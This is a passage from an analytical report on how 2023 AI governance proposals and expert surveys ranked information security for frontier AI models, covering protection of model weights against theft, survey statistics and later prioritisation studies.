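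The institute wanted governments to mandate watermarks, which developers insert either by hiding information in the weights or by training the model to react in a particular way to special inputs. If the model turns up where it shouldn't, the developer can prove where it came from and take legal action. This might well have deterred whoever leaked LLaMA, which Meta had given to researchers on conditions. But a lawsuit wouldn't deter a foreign spy agency, and a watermark doesn't recover the stolen copy, so the institute overstated its case when it called watermarking effective protection against stealing.

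In July, Anderljung and colleagues treated theft as one of the ways dangerous models spread. The four minimum standards they proposed were risk assessment, outside scrutiny, release rules that depend on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. Security was not among them, and it comes up mostly in connection with other measures. A development licence could require enough security to protect models from theft, and a developer whose model turns out too dangerous to release should guard it or consider deleting it. They also noted that a regulator that collects sensitive information about models becomes a target itself and has to protect that information.

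They thought licences might become warranted once models could pose severe risks, with security as one of the conditions. But they also stressed that dangerous abilities can go unnoticed, and conceded in a footnote that we may not learn how important it was to contain a model until after someone has stolen it. That is a good argument for introducing the security rule before the rest of the licence.

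They quoted Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, in favour of a licensing regime under which the most capable models would need "certain guarantees of security before they are deployed". This requirement would apply later than Muehlhauser's, which covers training.

Fist and colleagues, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sent their views to the White House science office on 20 July. They wanted the government to track data centres capable of producing frontier models and require them to meet minimum cybersecurity standards. They said labs should "at the very least" follow basic standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO 27001. A company could satisfy these general-purpose frameworks and still be unable to keep out a nation-state attacker. The submission is more useful on the conflict between two popular requests, outside testing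 and strong security, because each new person with access to a model gives attackers another way in. Fist and colleagues recommended that testers generally work at the lab, so that nobody has to send the model over the internet.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. He said bad actors could build their own AI, steal it from a company's servers, or adapt an openly available model. He recommended three classes of policy: securing the supply chain, from chip-making machines to finished models; mandatory testing; and funding for the science of testing. As part of the first, he said companies like his "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" when storing their models.

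Amodei explained how the first class helps the others, though he didn't say it was the most important. He argued that keeping the technology out of rivals' hands would let the United States impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. This is roughly Karnofsky's argument about cautious developers, with the United States as the cautious developer. It also appeals to the competitive instinct that Karnofsky distrusted in governments, and a senator could agree to protect the lead without supporting the rules.

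Amodei's request would also have burdened his own company. Anthropic had shared its views on good security practice with the government and other labs, but was still "moving to implement" them. Four days earlier, Anthropic and six other companies had made pledges at the White House that covered cybersecurity and insider threats, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Amodei was asking for a standard that companies couldn't quietly drop. A strict standard costs a large lab less, relative to its budget, than a small one, so self-interest can't be ruled out.

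| Proposal | Date in 2023 | Place of security | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | February | Last of four lesser suggestions | "Encourage and amplify investments in information security" | Encouragement, possibly enforcement |
| Future of Life Institute | 12 April | Fifth of seven, no stated ranking | "Introduce measures to prevent and track AI model leaks" | Mandatory watermarks |
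| Muehlhauser | 17 April | Items 5 and 8 of twelve, expressly in no order | "extra-stringent information security protections" | Legal requirement, plus research funding |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July | Outside the four minimum standards | "sufficient security measures in place to protect their models from theft" | Possible condition of a development licence |
| Fist and colleagues | 20 July | Last of four practices for labs | "Strong cybersecurity practices, with regard to relevant standards" | Condition of government contracts; requirement for some data centres |
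| Amodei | 25 July | Part of the first of three classes, no stated ranking | "stringent cybersecurity standards" | Legal requirement |

These six judgements, like the lists for companies, are not independent of one another. Muehlhauser sat on the board of Amodei's company. Anderljung and colleagues, whose co-authors included Fist, thanked Muehlhauser and Karnofsky for feedback. Even the Future of Life Institute took its blueprint for a national AI agency from Anton Korinek, another of the co-authors.

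Amodei told the senators that Anthropic vocally supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power for researchers. But Muehlhauser guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful, because it would speed up AI research and give more people the means to train dangerously large models.

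## What the May 2023 expert survey found on security

Each list discussed so far reflects its own author's choices. In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked a larger group about fifty statements. Several concerned security, from an ordinary plan for handling break-ins to defences as good as a spy agency's. The results give a better idea than the lists of how widely the field supported security and which measures it liked best.

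### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

The seven authors, all at GovAI, invited 92 people to take the survey. They chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and jobs, among other things. This is a purposive sample, meaning that people were chosen for what they know and not at random. Between 26 April and 8 May, 51 people replied, a response rate of 55.4 percent, which is high for a survey of AI experts.

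Many of the respondents worked for the companies that the survey was about. Twenty-five were at "AGI labs", the paper's term for frontier labs, which included Microsoft and Meta as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Thirteen were at universities, thirteen at think tanks or other nonprofits, and none in government. The paper gives the share of lab staff as 43.9 percent, but that is a share of the 57 answers given, since respondents could name more than one sector. Lab staff made up 49 percent of the 51 respondents. A reviewer quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* worried about a tilt towards safety-minded people in a sample with over 40 percent from labs.

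Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Besides Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and the others mentioned earlier, they include Jason Matheny of RAND, and Toby Shevlane and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Eleven of the 33 gave Google DeepMind as their employer and one gave Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, though some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked there. Several of the 33 had written or commented on the lists in the last two sections, so the survey partly counts the same opinions again. Nobody can tell how much, because the survey collected names separately from answers.

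Each statement said that AGI labs should do something. Respondents could rate it on a scale from -2 to 2, where -1 meant somewhat disagree, 0 neither agree nor disagree, and 1 somewhat agree, or answer "I don't know". They had to respond to 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. Half of them finished within 11 minutes, and the average respondent answered about 45 statements, so they spent roughly 15 seconds on each.

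Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from labs' existing practices, practices labs had said they would adopt, published proposals, and conversations with colleagues. Ladish and Wasil, who had both written on what labs should do, were among those who gave suggestions. On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the researchers held a one-hour online workshop on how to develop and apply such practices. Twenty-one of the people they had invited to the survey came, and the researchers reminded them to fill it in, so some may have answered after discussing the subject with the researchers.

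### The six security statements

Schuett and colleagues grouped six statements under information security when discussing the results, but respondents did not see this grouping. The last column of the table counts everyone who answered the statement, including those who answered "I don't know", but the averages exclude them.

| Statement | What AGI labs should do | Average rating | Place among the 50 | Agreed, somewhat or strongly |
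|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident response plan (optional) | Plan how to respond to security incidents such as cyberattacks | 1.74 | 8th | 38 of 39 (97.4%) |
| Protection against espionage (optional) | Take "adequate measures" against spying by states or by other companies | 1.63 | 15th | 37 of 38 (97.4%) |
| Industry sharing of security information (optional) | Tell each other about threats and security incidents | 1.49 | 20th | 35 of 38 (92.1%) |
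| Security standards | Comply with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, adapted to AGI | 1.48 | 21st | 40 of 51 (78.4%) |
| Dual control (optional) | Have at least two people make critical decisions about developing and deploying models | 1.43 | 23rd | 32 of 38 (84.2%) |
| Military-grade information security | Match security to the models' capabilities, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies" | 1.40 | 25th | 45 of 51 (88.2%) |

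All six security statements are in the top half of the fifty. Their average agreement score is about 1.53, compared with 1.39 for all fifty. Only one respondent disagreed with protecting labs against espionage, and nobody disagreed with sharing security information.

Security also has the second-highest average score among the survey's subjects, behind what labs should do after releasing a model, such as monitoring how people use it, which averages 1.71. Development, risk management and outside scrutiny average between 1.42 and 1.47, deployment 1.21 and communication 1.17. These averages depend on which statements the survey included. Security ranks second because none of its statements scored low, whereas development includes both testing for dangerous capabilities (1.88) and registering large training runs with a government (1.06).

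The statement on military-grade security is the most demanding of the six and has the lowest average agreement. Thirty people strongly agreed with it, fifteen somewhat agreed, two neither agreed nor disagreed, one somewhat disagreed, two strongly disagreed, and one didn't know. In total, 5.9 percent disagreed. That is still remarkable support for the idea that private companies should protect their files at least as well as spy agencies do. The word "eventually" probably helped, because respondents could agree without thinking that any company needed such security in 2023.

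The statement on espionage concerns much the same attackers as the one on military-grade security. Adequate protection against a determined state may well require something close to military-grade security, yet that statement's average was lower, at 1.40 compared with 1.63 for espionage. The comparison isn't exact, because 13 people skipped the espionage question, while everybody had to answer the military-grade one. But the share who strongly agreed was also lower, at 59 percent compared with 71, and it seems likely that the more demanding wording made respondents somewhat less enthusiastic.

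The rankings in the table are imprecise. The average for military-grade security has a standard error of 0.14, a measure of how much it could easily vary by chance, and many of the fifty averages are closer together than that. If two respondents had strongly agreed instead of somewhat agreeing, military-grade security would have ranked 22nd instead of 25th. The difference between 20th and 25th place is therefore not meaningful, though the difference between 8th and 25th probably is.

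### Staff checks, sealed-off models and copies of the weights

Three more statements belong under information security as this report uses the term, although the authors put them elsewhere:

- Rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees averaged 1.33, and 31 of 38 agreed.
- Containing models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, for example by cutting them off from outside networks, also averaged 1.33, and 41 of 51 agreed.
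- Having a system to track all copies of a powerful model's weights averaged 1.31, and 30 of 39 agreed.

With these three added, the average for security falls from 1.53 to 1.46, still a little above the average for the whole survey.

The statement on tracking weights has the lowest average of the nine security statements. This is odd, because the strategists worried most about someone copying the weights, and a lab that doesn't know where its copies are will struggle to protect them. Only one respondent disagreed, and only somewhat, while five neither agreed nor disagreed and three didn't know. Perhaps respondents weren't sure what a tracking system would involve or whether it could work, but Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons.

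Respondents were more divided about open-sourcing models than about security. Forty-three of 51 agreed that labs shouldn't open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is sufficiently safe, but seven disagreed, and the average score was 1.25. No more than three people disagreed with any security statement.

### The seven who didn't know

The statement on security standards shows how much depends on the way one counts. Thirty-one people strongly agreed, nine somewhat agreed, one neither agreed nor disagreed, nobody somewhat disagreed, three strongly disagreed, and seven answered "I don't know". The sum of the ratings is

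31 × 2 + 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × (−2) = 65.

Schuett and colleagues calculated the average rating, 1.48, from the 44 people who gave one (65/44). They calculated the share who agreed, 78 percent, from all 51 people (40/51). Without the seven who gave no rating, the share would be 91 percent (40/44).

Seventy-eight percent of all respondents supported security standards, as did 91 percent of those with an opinion. By the first measure, security standards were clearly the least popular of the six statements. By the second, they were level with dual control (91 percent) and military-grade security (90 percent). Only three respondents opposed security standards, and the others who did not support them had no opinion.

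The paper attributes the "I don't know" answers to the statement being too specific, because it named ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST framework as examples. That is plausible, but the answers also reflect the respondents' backgrounds. They were experts on AI and its governance, not necessarily on security, and one in seven had no view on whether AI companies should follow two of the best-known standards in information security.

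Respondents were noticeably less supportive of a very similar statement about risk management than of the one about security standards. The risk management statement asked labs to adopt a company-wide system for managing risks, and it also named two examples and called for adapting them to AGI. It averaged only 1.00, and 13 people said they didn't know.

It is harder to explain why three people strongly disagreed with security standards. No other statement drew as many strong objections, not even the proposals with the lowest average agreement. The objectors may have thought the standards too weak for their purpose, too burdensome, or a box-ticking exercise.

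### Lab staff and everyone else

People who would have to live with tight security might like it less than people who only recommend it. The paper lists averages for the lab staff and for 22 others. The averages exclude four people who worked elsewhere or didn't name a sector. The number of people behind each average is in brackets.

| Statement | Lab staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident response plan | 1.77 (22) | 1.86 (14) |
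| Protection against espionage | 1.68 (22) | 1.62 (13) |
| Industry sharing of security information | 1.55 (22) | 1.46 (13) |
| Security standards | 1.27 (22) | 1.79 (19) |
| Dual control | 1.70 (20) | 1.33 (12) |
| Military-grade information security | 1.28 (25) | 1.59 (22) |
| Background checks | 1.62 (21) | 1.17 (12) |
| Model containment | 1.25 (24) | 1.41 (22) |
| Tracking model weights | 1.35 (20) | 1.38 (13) |

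Lab staff supported security standards less than other respondents did (1.27 against 1.79), and also military-grade security (1.28 against 1.59). They were more supportive of background checks and dual control, which a company can introduce without outsiders setting the level. These differences might mean that lab staff support security as long as they control it.

Schuett and colleagues tested every statement for differences between sectors and found none that was statistically significant. The gap on security standards is 0.52, only 1.6 times its standard error of about 0.32, and researchers usually look for about twice. The gap on military-grade security is barely larger than its standard error. Comparing groups on fifty statements will also produce a few large gaps by chance, so Schuett and colleagues set a stricter threshold than usual. They also warned that with so few people, their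 tests could easily miss a real difference.

The two gaps come from a very few people. The paper doesn't give individual answers by sector, but it does give each group's average, standard error and size, along with the overall totals. On security standards, these figures fit together only if all three people who strongly disagreed worked at labs. Without them, the lab average would be 1.79, the same as everyone else's. On military-grade security, all three who disagreed must also have worked at labs. Sixteen of the 25 lab staff and 14 of the 22 others strongly agreed with it, which is 64 percent of each group.

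The one objector to protection against espionage was also at a lab, so nobody in the other group opposed any of these three measures. Little can be concluded from this, because a single person who rejected almost everything, or who read the scale backwards, could account for much of the opposition to security. Someone at a lab also strongly disagreed with having outsiders attack a model to find its flaws, and someone at a lab strongly disagreed with using state-of-the-art safety techniques. The published totals don't show whether there was such a person.

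Lab staff were also more likely to answer the optional questions. Twenty-two of the 25 rated protection against espionage, but only 13 of the 22 others did. The 97.4 percent agreement on it therefore comes from a group with an even larger share of lab staff than the survey as a whole. This probably made little difference to the result, because the two groups' averages on espionage were almost identical (1.68 and 1.62).

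One of the paper's main findings is that lab staff agreed more with the fifty statements overall, with an average of 1.54, against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people at think tanks and nonprofits. The paper interprets this as a sign that people closer to the technology support the practices more strongly, but its own tables don't support this. Averaging the scores for all fifty statements, weighted by how many people rated each one, gives about 1.44 for both lab staff and everyone else.

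The statistical test behind that finding also seems to contain an error. It compares each rating from one group with each rating from the other, so its result, U, can't exceed the number of such pairs. Twenty-five lab staff could give at most 1,250 ratings and 13 people from think tanks and nonprofits at most 650, which makes at most 812,500 pairs, but the paper reports a U of 1,106,715. The averages for single statements seem unaffected, since those for the security statements match the published counts of answers. But there is no good reason to believe that lab staff were more favourable to safety measures in general, so it isn't surprising that they were about as favourable to security as everyone else.

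### Security beside the most and least popular proposals

The five statements with the highest averages were:

- assessing a powerful model's risks before deploying it (1.90)
- testing models for dangerous capabilities (1.88)
- having third parties audit a model before deployment (1.80)
- restricting how people can use a model after release (1.80)
- having outside teams attack a model to find its flaws before deployment (1.76)

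Forty-seven of 51 people strongly agreed with the first of the five. Four of them assess how dangerous a model is, the fifth limits what users can do with it, and none protects a model from theft.

The five proposals with the lowest average scores were notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.44), not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones (0.64), letting researchers from other labs examine a model first (0.72), notifying the people a model will harm (0.89) and notifying a government (0.90). Most of these would have a lab share its plans or models with outsiders, including competitors. The proposal not to deploy much more capable models, which would have a lab give up an advantage it had already won, drew the most opposition. Even so, only 16.2 percent disagreed with it, and all fifty averages were above zero.

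The five most popular statements averaged 1.83, the six security statements 1.53, and the five least popular 0.72, so security was much closer to the top than to the bottom. If every respondent agreed with a statement, an average of 1.83 would mean that 83% strongly agreed, and 1.53 would mean that 53% did. Very few respondents opposed the top five or the security statements, so the gap between those two groups comes mostly from how many people chose "strongly" over "somewhat" agree.

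Outside audits can conflict with tight security, as Fist and colleagues warned. Even so, at least 22 of the 51 respondents must have strongly agreed with both, since 43 strongly agreed with audits and 30 with military-grade security. Workshop participants raised a related question, how outsiders could scrutinise models without learning sensitive information, and left it for future research.

*New Survey*, the summary that Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues published in June, focuses on the five most popular practices. Its text mentions only one security measure, the sharing of security information, as one of seven statements that nobody disagreed with. The other five security measures appear in the full list at the end.

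Respondents also suggested another fifty practices that they thought were missing, ranging from protecting whistleblowers to preventing harm to AI systems that might be sentient. One suggestion, that labs should carry out simulated cyberattacks on their own systems, was clearly about guarding models against attackers.

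## Whether experts who agreed on security also put it first

Schuett and colleagues suggested that American regulators and legislators could use their survey to prioritise among policy interventions. Although 88 percent of the experts wanted military-grade information security, the survey doesn't show that the field thought security was one of the most important things to work on.

The experts approved of almost everything, so their agreement on security doesn't show whether they put it first. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each statement, and only 4.5 percent of the 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement. For 33 of the 50 statements, the median rating (the middle one when all are put in order) was 2, the highest possible. Those 33 include all six security statements, but also the statements about appointing a chief risk officer and explaining publicly how the lab makes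 big decisions.

Respondents could also give every statement the top mark, so they did not have to choose between them. At least 22 strongly agreed with both military-grade security and outside audits. If a lab could do only one of the two, anywhere from none to all 22 might choose security.

If experts agreed more strongly with what they would put first, the average ratings roughly rank their priorities, and security didn't come first. The highest-rated security statement was eighth, and it covered only having a plan for responding to break-ins, which is much cheaper than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

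Schuett and colleagues didn't follow the averages when they advised labs on where to look. They singled out third-party audits, tests for dangerous capabilities, and risk management. For risk management, they wanted labs to have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and a company-wide framework for managing risks. Each of these four measures had a lower average than any of the six security statements. The researchers apparently chose them because, judging by public information, the labs had no such team, officer or committee.

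Looking for gaps is a sensible way to set priorities, but it requires knowing what each lab already does, which the questionnaire didn't cover. One of two evaluators for the Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research papers, made a similar complaint. The evaluator could agree that labs needed better risk management, but found it hard to see how the survey's results supported that conclusion. A search for gaps might well have put security near the top, since Anthropic's security team had consisted of two part-timers a year earlier.

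### Statements without dates or prices

The Unjournal published its two evaluations of the paper in May 2025. Both evaluators rated it highly but doubted that agreement with such general statements shows much about what people would support in practice. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists this doubt among the paper's key limitations. David Reinstein and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (2025) collected the evaluators' main criticisms in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, including the question of whether respondents would still support outside audits, or outside teams attacking a model to find its flaws, if these significantly delayed product releases.

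Schuett and colleagues suspected that respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. They still called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could take the practices with broad support and work out the details.

"Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance" reasonably aimed to find common ground on best practices, but its results don't show how highly experts prioritised security. People who agree on a general goal often disagree once they learn what it would displace, and "adequate measures" against espionage could mean anything from staff training to a purpose-built data centre. A more revealing question would be whether a lab should still adopt military-grade security if every release came six months later and most researchers lost direct access to the weights. A yes would be some evidence that the respondent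 gave security priority.

The statements had no dates either. Schuett and colleagues conceded that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now, or within a year or two, while others may have had in mind three to five years, or the approach of AGI. This probably doesn't matter much for most of the fifty practices, since a lab without a chief risk officer, for example, can appoint one fairly quickly. But Karnofsky thought strong security could take years to build. One person might strongly agree with military-grade security because she wants labs to start building it that summer, and another because he expects them to need it in the 2030s. Their answers would be identical, though only the first person gives security priority in 2023.

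The researchers responded by asking readers to treat the ratings as opinions of each practice's overall idea, with the details of why, how and when still open. This is closer to a concession than a rebuttal. Cost was a concern that spring. When the researchers asked their workshop participants what was holding up best practices, one answer was that labs might accept lower profits in exchange for more safety only if other labs did the same.

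Another problem is that four of the six security statements were optional, and 12 or 13 of the 51 respondents skipped each of those four. Schuett and colleagues said the survey's length limited how many practices they could ask about. They mentioned the smaller number of answers only as one possible reason for finding no significant differences between sectors on individual statements.

Even if nobody who skipped one of these statements would have agreed with it, support would still be 75 percent for the incident response plan, 73 percent for protection against espionage, 69 percent for sharing security information and 63 percent for dual control. So a majority of the sample supported each of the four.

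The order of the statements is much less certain. Protection against espionage ranked 15th of fifty, with an average of 1.63. If the 13 people who skipped it had all been neutral, the average would be 1.22 and the statement would rank 38th. If they had all strongly agreed, the average would be 1.73 and it would rank 10th. The true average is probably nearer the published one, since people who skip a question in an 11-minute survey may just be in a hurry. But the averages are also close together, so it matters little whether a security statement ranked 15th or 25th.

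### Who was answering

Schuett and colleagues admitted that their list of experts was probably biased towards people they knew, and that those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. They were less worried that only 51 of the 92 people they invited had replied, because the 92 included many of the leading experts in a small field. This makes the survey better evidence of what that field thought in 2023 than of whether security deserves priority, because people in the same field can overlook the same things. They recommended that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

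One of the evaluators pointed out another bias: some of the fifty statements came from what labs already did or had said they would do, so lab staff could be expected to agree with them. The evaluator wanted an explicit criterion for choosing statements. The bias probably affects the milder security statements most, since any large company is likely to have some plan for dealing with a cyberattack. It affects military-grade security least, because no lab had it.

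Several people behind the lists in the earlier sections also took or ran the survey. The named respondents include Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Matheny, as well as seven people who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*: Tantum Collins, Shahar Avin, Joslyn Barnhart, Gillian Hadfield, Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Jess Whittlestone. Schuett and Anderljung, who helped run the survey, also co-wrote that paper.

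Support for military-grade security extended well beyond the ten respondents who had been publishing proposals. Even if all ten strongly agreed with it, 35 of the other 41 respondents also agreed. In that case, excluding the ten would lower agreement from 88 to 85 percent and the average from 1.40 to 1.25.

The overlap means the survey can't count as independent confirmation of the lists. Combining the survey with the lists doesn't produce a ranking either, since most of the lists were unranked.

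### Surveys that bring in money

Rethink Priorities had already asked a question closer to which goals people would put first. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities' examples, from global health, were better or cheaper malaria vaccines and higher literacy in sub-Saharan Africa. In October and November 2022, it contacted 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future. It got 107 replies, about twice as many as Schuett and colleagues did.

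Respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could get through the development of transformative AI with good results. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. An analyst could use these answers to check whether people who expect powerful AI soon favour different goals from people who expect it later. That would be especially useful for security, since the case for starting early depends so much on when powerful AI arrives.

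A question about funding is a better measure of priorities than one about agreement because it makes people think about money, but it still doesn't produce a ranking. Unless the question also fixed a total budget, a respondent could support funding for all 53 goals.

The results aren't fully public. Rethink Priorities announced the survey without them and at first let people read a summary on request. It later opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because the researchers had changed their view of the risks and benefits and partly because they had reached the limit on how many people could be given access. Rethink Priorities still expects readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The public record therefore shows what respondents were asked to judge, but not their answers.

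Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both worked, commissioned the survey. Their 2023 lists came out three and five months after it closed, and they had quite possibly seen the results by then. If so, their lists reflect the field's opinions a little more than they seem to and are even less independent of one another.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, May 2025) also included a sum of money in its question. In it, 53 experts rated areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance, meaning how likely it was to significantly reduce harm from AI, and for tractability, meaning how far $10 million could advance it. This separates two judgments that a respondent in 2023 had to combine in one answer. A person might think that stopping state spies matters enormously and also that $10 million would hardly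 make a difference.

O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only the areas they had personal expertise in, which makes the ratings better informed but harder to compare across areas. Suppose five security engineers rate the protection of model weights at 4.5 and five interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, rate their own subject at 4.5. The equal scores don't mean that anyone thinks the two are equally important, because no one rated both. The survey was also about research, whereas much of what strategists asked of labs, such as background checks or guarded server rooms, depends more on money and willing managers than on new science.

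### Surveys that limit the choice

More than 20 experts from cybersecurity, national security, technical research, policy and other fields contributed to *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026). They had to identify the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities. The researchers conducted interviews, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the options. The paper ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, so a very expensive measure that would help a great deal doesn't have to be in both rankings.

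All of the options were within AI security, however, so the experts ranked security work only against other security work. They assumed that security was worth the money. A funder therefore can't use their rankings to decide whether to hire a security engineer or a model tester.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a broader comparison, but of risks rather than remedies. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. The 272 experts put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information among the most important of 24 risks. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

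Whether the concern about weapons and cyberattacks supports guarding model weights depends on how attackers get their AI. Security is one of the most important remedies if they steal it from a frontier lab. If they download open weights or pay for an ordinary subscription, security does very little, and restrictions on customers matter more.

The most direct test was a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). It asked 76 experts about 27 measures, covering four kinds of risk: to critical infrastructure, to democratic processes, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from discrimination and bias. The experts said whether they thought each measure would be effective. They also had to choose ten of the 27, whereas the respondents in 2023 could support every measure.

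Three measures stood out both in the ratings and among the ten choices: reporting safety incidents together with sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed with each of them for all four kinds of risk, and more than 40 percent included each in their ten. (Someone choosing ten measures at random would include any given one 37 percent of the time, so 40 percent by itself isn't a high bar.)

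"Advanced information security" got a mixed response and is not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritized. The eight do include one form of security, sharing information about threats, but that measure was bundled with incident reporting and is about labs talking to each other rather than keeping out spies.

There are several reasons not to treat this result as an overall judgment of security. Protection against theft would be unlikely to do well on discrimination or democratic processes, since a model can be biased or spread falsehoods without being stolen. A strategist who worries mainly about catastrophe would care most about the weapons category, where theft matters far more. Uuk and colleagues also left out costs, and warned that agreeing a measure would work isn't the same as endorsing it. Their study also overlapped with the 2023 survey, since some of the named respondents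 took part in both and Noemi Dreksler of GovAI worked on both.

Still, this is the closest thing to a direct comparison between security and the other requests, and security ranked in the middle. This roughly matches the invented example near the start, where all ten strategists supported protecting the weights but none ranked it first.

In their comments, some experts called advanced information security a "bare minimum" and a "no-brainer". An expert who thinks that may well leave it out of their ten choices in favour of measures that need an advocate. So its middling place among those choices could mean that experts thought security less useful than audits, or that they assumed labs would do it anyway. These two explanations call for opposite responses from a funder, and the assumption is safe only if labs are doing it.

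## Why security met so little opposition

Hardly anyone in 2022 or 2023 argued against protecting AI models from theft. Readers of the strategists' lists didn't criticize the security items, Tyler Cowen objected to other things, and no more than three of the 51 experts in the May 2023 survey disagreed with any security statement. Nobody recorded why, and Schuett and colleagues didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so any explanation is an inference from what advocates said and from which other requests ran into trouble.

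A request is uncontroversial within a group if few members object to it, even if it isn't important, cheap or widely adopted. Telling other labs before deploying a powerful model would take only an email, yet this proposal had the lowest average agreement of the fifty in the survey. Labs may have been doing it anyway. Schuett and colleagues noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, and thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence. By contrast, most of the experts agreed with military-grade security, though it would be very expensive and no lab had it.

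A request can also be uncontroversial and fairly minor. Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, recommended moving old copies of a model into encrypted storage that takes hours to open, with an alarm that goes off if someone tries. Her advice is in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews. It's hard to imagine anyone objecting to this measure, but it seems very unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service by itself.

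Security wasn't the only subject that met no resistance. Of the seven survey statements that nobody disagreed with, only one was about security (labs telling each other about threats). The other six were about assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting how people use models, screening customers, publishing an alignment strategy, and putting a significant fraction of staff on safety, which could cost a company a lot more than a better firewall.

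### Something for every fear

Karnofsky gave one explanation in Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast published on 31 July. He said that no matter which risk from AI you worry about, you don't want just anyone to be able to steal a system and retrain it. His examples ranged from familiar risks, such as misaligned AI and weapons development, to more exotic ones, such as "mind crime", the mistreatment of AI systems that have feelings. If a company addresses any of these dangers by training its model to behave well, someone who steals the model could retrain it to behave badly.

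Wiblin took up the idea in October with Tantum Collins, who had worked at DeepMind and in the White House science office and was about to return to the White House (Wiblin and Harris, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, 2023). Wiblin was looking for policies that could attract a coalition. He reasoned that if a proposal helps three groups out of ten and the other seven think it's neutral at worst, advocates can get it passed and then move on to something that helps the seven. His example was very strong cybersecurity for frontier models. Collins said that was "totally right, actually", and then talked about using AI to find cures for diseases.

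When 80,000 Hours reprinted this exchange in 2025, it chose a heading that described information security as "a rare AI issue that unifies everyone". The conversation doesn't support anything that strong. Wiblin was guessing what most people think, and Collins agreed in a few words. They also thought that several other ideas had broad appeal, including research on interpretability, public money for safety and ethics work, techniques for training on private data, and easier visas for skilled workers. Collins's agreement still counts for something, since he knew both a lab and the government from the inside. (He had also answered the May survey, so he isn't an entirely new witness.)

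Among the groups Wiblin listed, theft matters to people who worry about extinction, misuse, national security or hacking. It matters much less to people who worry about consumer protection, or about AI slowly making society worse as social media may have, because those harms come from products that companies sell openly. So security helps with several of these worries and seems to conflict with none, which is roughly what Wiblin claimed.

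The case for security depends on the developer being a better keeper of the model than the thief. Karnofsky said openly that he wanted "the people with good values" to control more of the most powerful systems. Someone who thinks the labs are the main danger has little reason to want their models locked up. Karnofsky had some sympathy with this fear too. He called a world where AI does exactly what people want "very scary", partly because the person in charge could be a head of state with terrible values. Guarding a model against outsiders doesn't protect against a bad owner. 80,000 Hours lists projects he now wants to see, including measures to stop anyone from adding "secret loyalties" to models, and these measures may have to work against a company's own executives.

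A bigger problem is that the explanation fits too many requests. Karnofsky told Wiblin almost the same thing about testing, saying that you should want to measure whatever risk worries you before deploying a system. The survey respondents did strongly support testing. But a pause in AI development would also help with nearly every fear on Wiblin's list, and people disagreed bitterly about that.

### Karnofsky's test for acting early

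In his essay for governments, Karnofsky explained that his advice to companies had emphasised steps with limited downsides that would be useful in a wide variety of possible futures. He told Wiblin he was very sympathetic to people who would rather deal with problems as they come up, and usually agreed with them, but that AI was an exception because it might move too fast. Choosing steps by his criteria lets people act early without having to trust their forecasts.

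Investing early in security makes sense whether advanced AI arrives soon or late. Karnofsky thought AI that could do most of what scientists do might be only a few years away, or might be thirty. If it's a few years away, a company that starts on security in 2023 is barely in time. If it's thirty, the company has spent money on security much earlier than it needed to, which is wasteful but not disastrous. Partial success also helps, because delaying a theft preserves more of the developer's lead.

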